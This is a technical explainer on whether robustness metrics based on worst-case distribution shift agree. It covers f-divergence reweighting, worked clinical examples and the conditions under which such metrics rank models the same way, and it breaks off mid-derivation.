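# Do different robustness metrics find the same worst-case distribution shift?

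## What a worst-case shift is and what a robustness metric has to fix

A robustness metric is a number that describes how badly a prediction model could perform once the data change. Developers usually test a model on data that resemble its training data, but the data it is used on may differ from the test data because the patients are older or the clinic has bought a new scanner. Statisticians call this difference a distribution shift. Many robustness metrics are calculated by searching a large collection of possible shifts for the one that harms the model's performance most, then measuring that harm. Two such metrics can pick out different shifts for the same model.

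For example, Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, took models trained to diagnose appendicitis on 430 children at a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, and tested them without changing them on 301 children at a hospital in Düsseldorf. The Düsseldorf children were younger (median age 10.1 years, against 11.5), and 76.2 percent of them had appendicitis, against 57.2 percent in Regensburg. One ultrasound variable, blood flow in the appendix, was missing for every Düsseldorf patient.

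The random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.96 in Regensburg and 0.85 in Düsseldorf. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with appendicitis a higher risk score than a random patient without it. The model's area under the precision-recall curve, another common score, was almost the same in both cities (0.94 in Regensburg and 0.95 in Düsseldorf). But random guessing would score 0.43 on this measure in Regensburg and 0.76 in Düsseldorf, so the model's lead over guessing shrank. Whether the model seems to do worse in Düsseldorf therefore depends on which of the two scores is reported.

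The researchers could learn this because they had the second hospital's data, which most developers lack. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models used in intensive care, found that more than two-thirds of the studies did not test on outside data. In studies that directly compared internal and outside data, AUROC was often nearly 0.05 to 0.1 lower on the outside data. Worst-case evaluation is an attempt to learn something about such drops before a second dataset exists.

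### The definitions

A loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. The expected loss is the average loss over a distribution, weighting each kind of case by how common it is. For this 0-or-1 loss, it is the error rate.

A shift set is the collection of changed distributions that a metric considers, and the shift size is how far a distribution in the set may lie from the original. The worst-case shift is the distribution in the set under which the model's expected loss is highest. The worst-case loss is the expected loss there. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, write it as

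$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Here X is the information the model receives about a patient, f(X) is the model's prediction, Y is the truth and ℓ is the loss. E with subscript P is the average under distribution P, the curly P is the shift set, and "sup" is the highest value the average reaches or approaches within that set.

The formula comes from distributionally robust optimization, a field that Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock a newsvendor should order when demand is uncertain. Researchers in that field also choose the decision, or the model, that makes the worst case as mild as possible. An evaluator keeps the model fixed and finds only its worst case, a problem Kuhn and colleagues call "nature's subproblem".

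Suppose a hypothetical model A misdiagnoses 5 percent of older children and 30 percent of younger ones, and younger children make up 20 percent of patients. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. Let the shift set contain every distribution in which the share of younger children is at most 40 percent and nothing else changes. The worst-case shift raises that share to 40 percent, which raises the loss to 0.15. Finding this shift takes no search because only one quantity can change, but the appendicitis models had 38 input variables.

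### Four choices

Anyone who builds a metric of this kind has to choose the loss, the kind of shift, the variables that may shift and the size of the shift.

The loss determines what counts as harm. An error rate counts a missed appendicitis and a needless operation equally. Cross-entropy, a loss for predicted probabilities, penalizes a confident mistake more than a hesitant one. A loss can also score the decision that follows from the predictions. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) found that the worst-case shifts for accuracy and for allocating a scarce resource often differ greatly.

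Measures of shift differ in the kind of change they allow. A reweighting measure lets existing cases become more or less common but adds no new ones, while a transport measure lets the cases themselves change and penalizes the change by how far they move. For example, a younger intake of patients is a reweighting, whereas an ultrasound machine that reads every appendix a millimetre too wide alters the cases. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction and notes that real deployments commonly involve both kinds of change.

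A robustness metric also has to specify which variables may shift. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, ask the user to name some variables whose distribution must stay fixed and others whose distribution may change. A hospital worried about how its doctors order blood tests can then keep the patient population fixed and vary only their ordering decisions. Without that restriction, the search may find a shift the hospital wasn't asking about, such as a change in patients' ages.

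The size of the shift is probably the hardest choice, though it looks like the easiest. Thams and colleagues give an example in which a model diagnoses a disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. With no limit on the shift in test ordering, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. A limit helps only if it is tight enough. In their example, a search for the worst 20 percent of cases, applied to test ordering, still gives the same unrealistic hospital.

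Yet Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, suggest 20 percent as a natural choice, since a developer might want good performance for every subpopulation that makes up at least a fifth of the data. There is no real conflict, because whether a size is plausible depends on the variables it applies to. They have in mind groups that differ in attributes such as age and race, and a fifth of patients can easily share an age bracket. They also suggest setting the size from a group one cares about. In their data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, this gives 5 percent, the share of the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

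Sizes also can't be compared between kinds of change. A radius of 0.1 in a transport distance has the units of the data, such as millimetres, while a radius of 0.1 in the usual reweighting distances has no units. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong named the lack of guidance on choosing the set's shape and radius as the most important limitation of their approach.

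### Two ways to report the result

Reports usually fix the size of the shift and give the worst loss. If the share of younger children is capped at 40 percent, for example, model A's worst-case error rate is 15 percent. The alternative is to fix an unacceptable loss and give the smallest shift that causes it. If the hospital cannot accept a 20 percent error rate, the smallest shift that produces it for model A triples the share of younger children, from 20 to 60 percent.

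Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the second quantity as

$$I_y(P) = \inf_Q \{ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[R] \ge y \}$$

P is the original distribution, Q a changed one, R the loss and y the unacceptable level, and "inf" means the smallest value. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures reweighting as the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the probability under Q divided by the probability under P. For model A at 20 percent errors, it is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38. Gupta and Rothenhäusler's *The s-value* (2021) uses a similar idea to measure how small a shift would flip the sign of an estimated effect.

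Namkoong and colleagues argue that the unacceptable loss is much easier to choose than the size of the shift, because engineers and doctors can say how many errors they would tolerate, while hardly anyone can say whether a KL divergence of 0.1 is a lot. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) takes the same view. The argument seems right about the input, but the output is then a divergence, and 0.38 is as hard to picture as a result as it is as a setting. The second report therefore works best when somebody translates the shift back into patients, for example "the share of younger children triples". Namkoong and colleagues also prove that for high thresholds no estimator can keep improving at the usual rate with more data, because the answer comes to depend on rare, very bad cases.

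What a developer knows about the coming shift may also matter. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared fixing the size of the shift with fixing a tolerated loss as training methods. Fixing the size did better when the size of the shift was known but its direction was not. Fixing a tolerated loss could do better when the direction was known and the size was badly underestimated. Whether these results hold for evaluation is an open question.

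For a single model, the two reports read the same curve from different axes, but for two models they can give opposite rankings. Suppose model B misdiagnoses 10 percent of older children and 20 percent of younger ones.

| Share of younger children | Errors, model A | Errors, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (original data) | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| 30% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| 40% | 15.0% | 14.0% |
| 60% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
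| 100% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

If at most 30 percent of patients can be younger children, model A has the lower worst-case loss. If a 20 percent error rate is unacceptable, model B is more robust, because it reaches that rate only when every patient is a younger child.

### Same shift, same loss, same ranking

When people say that two metrics "agree", they may mean that both find the same worst-case shift, that both give the same worst-case loss, or that both rank a group of models in the same order.

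A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. The error rate and the rate of missed appendicitis may both peak under the same shift, when younger children are most common, and still rank two models differently because one model makes few errors but nearly all of them are misses. Two different shifts, such as a younger intake and a change in ultrasound practice, may each raise the error rate to 15 percent, and a model that does better than another on every possible patient will rank first under either shift.

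Unlike the first two questions, which concern one model at a time, the ranking question involves comparing several models. Each is scored at its own worst case, so the models at the top and bottom of a ranking may have been evaluated on different patients.

In pathology, different summaries of the same robustness measurements have ranked models differently. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) compares 20 encoders, models that turn images of tissue into lists of numbers. It gives every image a margin, which is positive if the image lies closer to the same kind of tissue from other medical centres than to different tissue from its own centre. Two encoders, Virchow2 and CONCH, had the same median margin of 0.20, but over the worst tenth of images the average margin was −0.11 for Virchow2 and −0.20 for CONCH. The choice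 of tail summary also changed the ranking. CONCH had fewer images with margins at or below zero than H-optimus-0 (22.5 against 31.5 percent), but a worse average over its worst tenth (−0.20 against −0.15).

### What the original data can supply

A reweighting search needs no records from the second hospital. It gives each case in the original data a weight, the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, and estimates the expected loss after the shift as the weighted average of the losses. In the example with model A, raising the share of younger children from 20 to 40 percent gives each younger child a weight of 2 and each older child a weight of 0.75, and the weighted error rate is 0.15.

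This assumes that the original data already contain every kind of case that will matter, if perhaps too rarely. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care, where events occur that never occur in an emergency department. The KL divergence from the original data to any distribution that includes such new cases is infinite. Namkoong and colleagues think this rarely matters in practice, since they reweight losses, which usually spread over a long continuous range. Reweighting old cases may indeed reproduce the average loss that a new kind of patient would cause, but the heavily weighted cases will still be old ones, and a doctor who studies them will learn nothing about the new patients.

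Some shifts between hospitals are of this kind. In one case study in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), a model that predicts hospital readmission lost 6.1 percent in accuracy when moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. Part of the loss arose because the two hospitals had extracted one variable, on patients' encounters, differently. Reweighting the academic hospital's records could not have produced a record extracted the other way. The missing blood-flow readings in Düsseldorf are a milder case. A search could imitate them, but only if some Regensburg patients also lacked the reading, and it would then have to rely on those patients alone.

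Other methods get past the limit by using a specified target population or generated data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates a model's expected loss in one particular target population. This helps when the developer knows where the model will be used, but it doesn't give a worst case. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) generates altered medical images to supply missing cases. Changes in performance on these images correlated at 0.95 with changes on real data from elsewhere.

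## Reweighting measures pick out the same cases and weight them differently

Developers testing the same model with the same loss can choose different reweighting measures. They may limit the KL divergence, limit the chi-squared divergence, or average the loss over the 20 percent of patients with the highest loss. All three methods give more weight to the patients on whom the model does worst, but they differ in how much weight each patient gets. The difference can be large enough to change what a doctor would conclude about the shift.

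### How the measures charge for a shift

Most reweighting measures belong to the f-divergences, a family that statisticians introduced in the 1960s. Suppose that case i has probability p_i in the original data and q_i after the shift. Its weight, as before, is w_i = q_i/p_i. The divergence is

$$D_\varphi(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_i p_i\, \varphi(w_i)$$

where φ is a convex function (its slope never falls) with φ(1) = 0. A case that stays as common as before costs nothing, and the cost grows as its weight moves away from 1. In the forms that Kuhn and colleagues list, φ(w) is w ln w − w + 1 for KL, (w − 1)² for chi-squared and ½|w − 1| for total variation, which measures the share of probability that moves from some cases to others.

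The shift set is a ball around the original data, with the shift size ρ as its radius. It contains every set of weights that are non-negative, average to 1 and have a divergence of at most ρ.

The worst-fraction average also fits this scheme, though somewhat awkwardly. For the worst share α of cases, φ is zero for weights up to 1/α and infinite above that, so the shift set contains every distribution in which no case becomes more than 1/α times as common (five times for the worst 20 percent). Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, call this φ "pathological" and do not consider the result a true divergence, because many different distributions lie at distance zero from the original. They also object that the set contains distributions too far from the original to be plausible as estimation errors. The derivation below still works for the worst-fraction average with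 small changes.

### Deriving the worst-case weights

The search looks for the weights in the ball that give the highest average loss, the sum of p_i w_i ℓ_i, where ℓ_i is the loss on case i. Lagrange's method replaces the two constraints with prices. Let λ be the price of a unit of divergence and η the price of a unit of probability. The search then maximizes

$$\sum_i p_i \big[\, w_i \ell_i - \lambda\, \varphi(w_i) - \eta\, w_i \,\big]$$

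Each case now has a term of its own, so the best weight for it makes the derivative of that term zero:

$$\varphi'(w_i) = \frac{\ell_i - \eta}{\lambda}$$

A case gets zero weight if its loss is too low for any positive weight to satisfy the equation. The Lagrange multipliers are set so that the weights average to 1 and the divergence from the original distribution equals the radius. For KL and chi-squared, η is the loss at which a case keeps its old frequency, so cases with higher losses become more common and those with lower losses become rarer.

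Since φ is convex, φ′ increases with the weight, so a case with a higher loss always gets at least as much weight. The same conclusion follows without calculus. If the lower-loss case of two equally common cases had the higher weight, swapping the weights would leave the divergence unchanged and raise the average loss, so the original weights could not have been the worst case. This argument also covers the worst-fraction average and total variation, where φ has corners or jumps.

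The measures differ in how fast the weight rises. For KL, φ′(w) = ln w, which gives

$$w_i = e^{(\ell_i - \eta)/\lambda}$$

Every extra unit of loss multiplies the weight by the same factor, and no case ever disappears entirely. For chi-squared, φ′(w) = 2(w − 1), and the weight is a straight line in the loss, cut off at zero:

$$w_i = \max\Big(0,\; 1 + \frac{\ell_i - \eta}{2\lambda}\Big)$$

Breuer and Csiszár solve the problem for the power divergences, a family that connects these measures through an exponent a, which sets how the weights vary with loss. At a = 1 the weights are exponential, at a = 2 they are linear, and at a = 3 they rise only with the square root of the loss. As a grows further, the curve flattens towards the weights of the worst-fraction average, which are 1/α for every case above a cut-off and zero below it.

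Total variation counts every unit of probability moved equally, regardless of where it comes from or goes. The worst-case shift within a given radius therefore takes probability from the cases with the lowest losses and gives all of it to the case with the highest loss. Cases in between keep a weight of 1.

### Five cases

Suppose a diagnostic model sees five equally common kinds of patient and delays the right diagnosis by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 days respectively. Its loss is the delay in days, so the mean loss is 2 days. Suppose also that each measure allows just enough reweighting of the patients to raise the mean to 3 days.

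| Delay in days | Chi-squared | KL | Worst 60 percent | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.74 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.30 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Radius | 0.5 | 0.27 | – | 0.27 |

In the chi-squared column, the weight rises by 0.5 per day of delay, which raises the mean by 0.5 × 2 = 1 because the losses have a variance of 2. In the KL column, each weight is 1.76 times the one above it. The worst 60 percent of patients are the last three kinds, each with weight 1/0.6. Under total variation, 0.27 of the probability has to move. Moving all 0.20 from patients with no delay adds 0.8 days to the mean, and moving a third of the probability from those with a one-day delay adds the remaining 0.2.

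No column decreases from one row to the next, as the derivation implies. Every measure therefore gives the same ranking of which patients matter most in the worst case, apart from ties.

But summaries of the shift can differ a lot. Suppose that the patients with a two-day delay are the younger children, who make up 20 percent of the original data. In the worst case their share falls to 15 percent under KL, stays at 20 percent under chi-squared and total variation, and rises to 33 percent under the worst-fraction average. All four columns have the same mean delay and put the patients in the same order, yet a developer using KL would report that an older intake is the danger, while one using the worst-fraction average would report that a younger intake is. The summaries differ because the two-day patients sit near the middle of the loss distribution. KL sets the break-even loss η at about 2.5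 days, so these patients become rarer, whereas the worst-fraction average puts them above its cut-off and treats them like the patients with a four-day delay. Conclusions about the cases with the highest losses are therefore much safer than conclusions about those in the middle.

Total variation has another peculiarity. The table assumes that the search may use only the five kinds of patient in the data, but the mathematical definition of total variation also allows new ones. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* sets out what happens then. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows that the worst-case loss for a radius ε is

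$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon} + \varepsilon M$$

where CVaR with subscript 1 − ε is the average over the worst 1 − ε share of cases and M is the highest loss that any case could have, recorded or not. With M = 4 and ε = 0.267 this gives 3 days, as in the table. If some patient outside the data could suffer a delay of 10 days, the same radius would give 4.6. KL and chi-squared rule this out, because for them φ grows faster than the weight itself and a new case would cost an infinite amount. For an error rate the question hardly matters, since M is 1 and any dataset with a mistake in it already contains the worst possible loss.

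### Small shifts and very large ones

When the radius is small, the choice between smooth f-divergences stops mattering. "Smooth" here means that φ has a continuous second derivative that is positive at 1, which KL and chi-squared satisfy and which total variation and the worst-fraction average do not. Close to a weight of 1, φ′(w) is approximately φ″(1)(w − 1), whatever φ is. Putting this into the condition for the worst case makes the weight linear in the loss, and the two constraints settle the rest:

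$$w_i \approx 1 + \sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{\varphi''(1)\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}}\;\big(\ell_i - \bar{\ell}\,\big)$$

Here ℓ̄ is the mean loss and Var(ℓ) is the variance of the loss, both in the original data. The choice of divergence affects the weights only through φ″(1), which changes their scale but not their pattern.

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) gives this result and the worst-case loss that follows from it, ℓ̄ + √(2ρ Var(ℓ)/φ″(1)). The paper's printed formula for the weights omits φ″(1) in both the main text and the appendix. This looks like a slip, since the intermediate steps of the appendix proof lead to the version that includes it. The omission makes no difference for KL, where φ″(1) = 1. For chi-squared in the form (w − 1)², φ″(1) = 2, and the printed weights would increase the mean loss by 41 percent more than the paper's worst-case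 loss formula does.

In the example with five kinds of patient, raising the mean delay from 2 to 2.1 days gives weights of 0.90, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.10 under both KL and chi-squared, to two decimals. The largest gap between the two sets of weights is 0.07 at a mean of 2.5 days and 0.30 at 3 days. The worst-fraction average and total variation give weights that differ from these however small the shift. At a mean of 2.1 days, the worst-fraction average lowers the weight of patients with no delay to 0.80 and raises all the others to 1.05. Total variation lowers the weight of patients with no delay to 0.875, raises the weight of those with the longest delay to 1.125 and leaves the rest unchanged.

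At the opposite extreme, all four measures agree again. Breuer and Csiszár show that once the KL radius reaches minus the logarithm of the share of the worst cases, the worst-case shift consists only of those cases. In the example, this happens at a radius of ln 5 (about 1.61) for KL, 4 for chi-squared and 0.8 for total variation, and at a fraction of 20 percent for the worst-fraction average. Such a shift is probably of little practical interest, since it describes a hospital where every patient waits four days. The weights therefore differ mostly for medium-sized shifts, which are the ones people tend to care about.

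When the loss is the plain error rate, smooth f-divergences that reach the same worst-case error rate give the same weights, whatever the size of the shift. The loss takes only two values, so all misdiagnosed patients share one weight and all correctly diagnosed patients share another, and the worst-case error rate determines both. If a model makes 10 percent errors and the worst case has 20 percent, every misdiagnosed patient gets a weight of 2 and every other patient a weight of 0.89, under KL, chi-squared or any other smooth divergence. The worst-fraction average also gives misdiagnosed patients a weight of 2, but it doesn't determine which of the correctly diagnosed patients to keep. A developer who measures only the error rate can therefore use any smooth divergence, but the weights won't show which mistakes are worse.

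### Equal radii are not equal shifts

A radius of 0.1 is on a different scale for each measure. In the example, it would raise the mean delay to 2.63 days under KL, 2.45 under chi-squared and 2.40 under total variation, but these differences don't make one measure more pessimistic than another.

Papers can scale the same divergence differently. Kuhn and colleagues include a factor of one half in total variation but not in chi-squared, while Gotoh and colleagues do the reverse. With their definitions, the same radius of 0.1 gives 2.63 days for chi-squared and 2.20 for total variation. Anyone who reports a radius should also report the divergence's formula.

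For smooth divergences and small shifts, dividing each radius by φ″(1) puts them on roughly the same scale. A KL radius of 0.1 then corresponds to a chi-squared radius of 0.2 in the form (w − 1)², and both give a mean of 2.63 days. The approximation becomes less accurate as shifts grow. At a mean of 3 days, the chi-squared radius is 0.5, so the conversion predicts a KL radius of 0.25, but the true value is 0.27.

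The same factor appears when statisticians choose the radius from the amount of data. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) uses

$$\rho = \frac{\varphi''(1)}{2n}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,1-\alpha}$$

where n is the number of records, m the number of possible outcomes and the last factor a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. (In this formula 1 − α is a confidence level.) A ball of this size contains the true distribution with approximately the chosen confidence. With 100 patients, five outcomes and 95 percent confidence, the radius is about 0.047 for KL and 0.095 for chi-squared, and each raises the mean delay by a little over 0.43 days. This rule makes the measures comparable, but it answers a question about sampling error. The ball shrinks as the first hospital collects more records, while the difference between that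 hospital and the next one stays as large as it was.

Two other ways of matching seem more useful for evaluation. One is to fix the worst-case loss and let each measure use whatever radius it needs, as in the table above. Breuer and Csiszár prove that, for any radius short of the extreme, the most harmful shift within that radius is also the smallest shift that does that much harm, so this method finds the same distribution as the usual search. Blanchet and colleagues base their stability measure on finding the smallest shift. Matching on loss removes the difference in severity, so any remaining difference must be in the weights.

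The other way to match the measures is to fix the largest weight, which for a hospital means that no kind of patient becomes more than, say, twice as common. With a largest weight of 2, the worst-case mean delay is 3.2 days for the worst-fraction average (the worst half of patients), 3.0 for chi-squared, 2.81 for KL and 2.8 for total variation. The worst-fraction average is always at least as high as the others in this comparison, because its shift set contains every reweighting within the limit. It is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who is confident only about the limit. Matching the worst-case loss is better for finding out whether two measures identify the same problem, because fixing the largest weight leaves the shifts unequal in harm.

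Matching can fail when losses have no upper limit. In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) studied losses with long-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal. For these distributions, every KL ball, however small, contains alternatives with an infinite mean, so the worst-case loss is infinite. This happens because the exponential weight grows faster with the loss than the tail shrinks. Power divergences with an exponent above 1, which include chi-squared, have the opposite weakness. Around a lognormal distribution, their most extreme alternatives are lognormals with a slightly larger variance parameter, which excludes the heavier tails that a cautious analyst may fear. Kruse and colleagues propose a family of divergences between the two.

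A KL search on a finite dataset always returns a finite worst-case loss, because the result cannot exceed the largest recorded loss. For a long-tailed loss such as the cost of treatment, the result will probably keep rising as more records are added. Error rates and other losses with a fixed maximum don't have this problem.

### Where the agreement stops

Reweighting measures put cases in the same order for a given model and loss. A different model may fail on other patients, and its worst-case shift will then give those patients more weight under every reweighting measure. Changing the loss can also reorder the cases. Absolute and squared error always rank predictions in the same order, so they favour the same cases, but a loss that counts a missed appendicitis as ten times worse than a needless operation may rank cases differently from the error rate.

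The result also assumes that the search may reweight each case according to its own loss, and so change the whole joint distribution of patient characteristics and diagnoses. This lets it reach the same error rate with a much smaller shift. Model A from the earlier example misdiagnosed 10 percent of patients, and reaching 20 percent by changing only the share of younger children took a KL divergence of about 0.38. Doubling the frequency of every misdiagnosed patient reaches 20 percent with a KL divergence of 0.044, and the share of younger children rises only from 20 to 24 percent. When only some attributes may shift, as in the method of Li and colleagues, the weights follow the average loss among patients who share those attributes. The ordering argument then applies to groups of patients, so a correctly diagnosed patient can gain weight by belonging to a group in which the model often fails.

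## Why metrics that agree on the cases can still rank two models differently

For any one model, reweighting metrics give the most weight to the same patients, but the ranking of two models also depends on how much weight those patients get. If one model fails moderately on many patients and another fails badly on a few, a metric that spreads its extra weight widely tends to rank the second model higher, while one that concentrates the weight tends to rank the first higher.

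### Two models whose curves cross

Suppose two models, C and D, diagnose the same ten equally common kinds of patient. Model C has a loss of 0.1 on eight kinds and 0.6 on the other two, so its mean loss is 0.20 and its standard deviation is 0.20. Model D has a loss of 0.1 on nine kinds and 1.0 on the last one, so its mean is 0.19 and its standard deviation is 0.27.

| Metric | Model C | Model D | Better model |
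|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, no shift | 0.20 | 0.19 | D |
| Worst 50 percent | 0.30 | 0.28 | D |
| Worst 20 percent | 0.60 | 0.55 | D |
| Worst 10 percent | 0.60 | 1.00 | C |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.325 | C |

The radius refers to the form (w − 1)².

The worst 20 percent of patients are two of the ten kinds. Model C fails on both, while model D fails on one and does well on the other, for an average of (1.0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. For D, the worst 10 percent includes only the kind it fails on. The models tie at a fraction of 18 percent, with D better at larger fractions and C better at smaller ones.

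The chi-squared search makes C's two bad kinds of patient twice as common and D's single bad kind 2.5 times as common. Both shifts have a divergence of 0.25, because a rarer kind of patient can grow by a larger factor at the same divergence. The result equals the average over the worst 50 percent of patients for C, but over the worst 40 percent for D. The worst-fraction average that matches a given chi-squared radius therefore depends on the model.

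The two ways of reporting robustness can conflict here as well. Let r be the square root of the chi-squared radius. The worst-case loss is then the mean plus r standard deviations, until only the bad cases are left:

$$\text{C: } 0.20 + 0.20\,r \qquad\qquad \text{D: } 0.19 + 0.27\,r$$

With a budget of r = 0.5, model C has the lower worst-case loss, as in the table. But if the hospital cannot accept a loss of 0.22, model D withstands the larger shift, since it reaches that loss at r = 0.11 and model C reaches it at r = 0.10. The lines cross at r = 0.14, where both losses are about 0.23. The rankings differ because the budget lies beyond the crossing and the unacceptable loss lies before it. The same thing happened with the share of younger children, where only one attribute could shift. Plotting both lines avoids the problem and takes almost no extra computation, since the search already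 computes points on them.

### When every metric must agree

For some pairs of models, the ranking never reverses. Suppose a developer reduces model D's loss on the last kind of patient from 1.0 to 0.6. D's mean loss is now 0.15, its average over the worst 20 percent is 0.35, and its average over the worst 10 percent is 0.60, the same as C's. Its worst-fraction average is no higher than C's at any fraction, so no reweighting metric of the kind discussed so far can rank it below C. This holds even if the one kind of patient D fails on is one that C diagnoses well.

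Mathematicians call this relation the increasing convex order. *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* (2026) notes that actuaries know it as the stop-loss order.  

An insurer can express it in terms of a deductible t, the part of each loss that the customer pays. If X is the loss of one model on a random patient and Y the loss of the other, X is the safer one when

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-t)_+] \le \mathbb{E}[(Y-t)_+] \quad \text{for every } t$$

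where the plus sign means that losses below t count as zero. As *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* also notes, the order has an equivalent form in terms of quantiles, which is the comparison of worst-fraction averages. The original models C and D fail the test in both directions. At t = 0 the two sides are 0.20 for C and 0.19 for D, and at t = 0.6 they are 0 for C and 0.04 for D.

The condition is enough when all cases are equally common because worst-case weights never fall as the loss rises, as the previous section derived, and any such set of weights is a weighted average of worst-fraction weights. In the chi-squared example, C's weights are three-quarters of the original distribution plus one quarter of the worst 20 percent, so its worst-case loss is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30.

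Suppose model E's worst-fraction average is no higher than model F's at every fraction. E's worst-case weights can be reassigned to F's patients in order of F's losses, with the largest weight on the largest loss. F's weighted loss then blends its worst-fraction averages in the same proportions as E's does, so it is at least as high as E's. The divergence is unchanged because it depends only on the sizes of the weights, not on which patients receive them. F's shift set therefore contains a shift at least as harmful as E's worst case.

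The condition is also necessary. If the worst-fraction curves of two models cross, the averages at two fractions on either side of the crossing rank the models differently. A quick check needs only each model's mean and maximum loss. If the model with the lower mean loss has the higher maximum loss, some pair of reweighting metrics will disagree about which model is better.

Li and colleagues prove a more general result. They take weighted averages of the worst-fraction averages at many fractions, then use the highest value over a set of possible weightings. Every metric built this way is a law-invariant coherent risk measure, and if the probability space is nonatomic, every law-invariant coherent risk measure can be built this way.

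"Law-invariant" means that the metric depends only on how the losses are distributed, so two models with the same distribution of losses get the same score even if they fail on different patients. A risk measure is "coherent" if it meets four conditions:

- A model with a lower or equal loss on every patient never gets a worse score.
- Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the score.
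- Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- Averaging two models' losses patient by patient gives a score no higher than the average of their scores.

"Nonatomic" means that any group of patients with a positive probability can be split into smaller groups. Ten indivisible kinds of patient don't meet this assumption, but the argument about equally common cases covers them. Li and colleagues consider the assumption mild and say their proof is not new, because the theorem is essentially a known result, the Kusuoka representation. Jonathan Li (2016), in *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures*, gives a slightly different form of it, where every such measure is the highest of a set of weighted averages that never give a larger loss less weight than a smaller one.

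The theorem reduces a very large family of metrics to one curve, the worst-fraction curve. The family includes KL, chi-squared and total variation searches over the recorded cases. If one model's curve is never above another's, no metric in the family can rank that model worse. This order between models also applies to some metrics outside the family. *Optimal Risk Allocation in Reinsurance Networks* (2017) defines it as a lower or equal average for every increasing convex function of the loss, such as the exponential.

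The result covers only law-invariant metrics, which depend only on the distribution of losses. A metric that lets only age shift also depends on which patients the model fails on, and a transport measure also depends on the model's losses on altered versions of the patients. For a metric that lets only certain attributes shift, the comparison still works if it uses the average loss of each group of patients who share the same attributes.

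Li and colleagues found both outcomes in their two applications. In the warfarin data, they compared linear regression, ridge regression and two kinds of tree-based model. The four models' curves nearly coincided down to the worst 5 percent of patients, where the loss was up to six times the average. The choice of fraction would hardly have affected the decision, and they concluded that the simple linear model was as robust as the others.

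The second application compared neural networks that classify land use in satellite images into 62 categories. On images from before 2014, a network called DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, 2.44, against 2.78 for a model built on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. But the CLIP model had lower loss on the worst subpopulations, defined by attributes such as region and year, and its lead grew as the subpopulations shrank. Average loss and worst-fraction loss therefore rank the two models differently. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model also had the lower average loss (2.84 against 2.94).

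With a limited test set, a developer sees only estimates of the curves. *Nonparametric two-sample tests for increasing convex order* (2009) develops statistical tests that compare the stop-loss curves of two samples. The tests need some care here because two models tested on the same patients don't produce independent samples. The estimates are least certain at the ends of the curves. With 300 test patients, the worst 1 percent is three people, and an apparent crossing at that end may be due to just one of them.

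### Why "robust accuracy" ranks models like accuracy

When the loss is the error rate, the curves cannot cross. A model with error rate p has an average loss of p/α over its worst fraction α of cases, or 1 if α is smaller than p, so a model with a lower p has a lower or equal value at every fraction. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves the corresponding result for f-divergence balls of any given radius. Worst-case error ranks two classifiers in the same order as ordinary error, except that all classifiers whose worst-case error reaches 100 percent tie.

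The proof takes only a few steps. As before, the search can give all misdiagnosed patients one weight and all correctly diagnosed patients another. This works for any convex φ, because averaging the weights within a group never raises the divergence. The search therefore only has to decide how far to push the error rate from p to some higher q, subject to

$$p\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right) + (1-p)\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right) \le \rho$$

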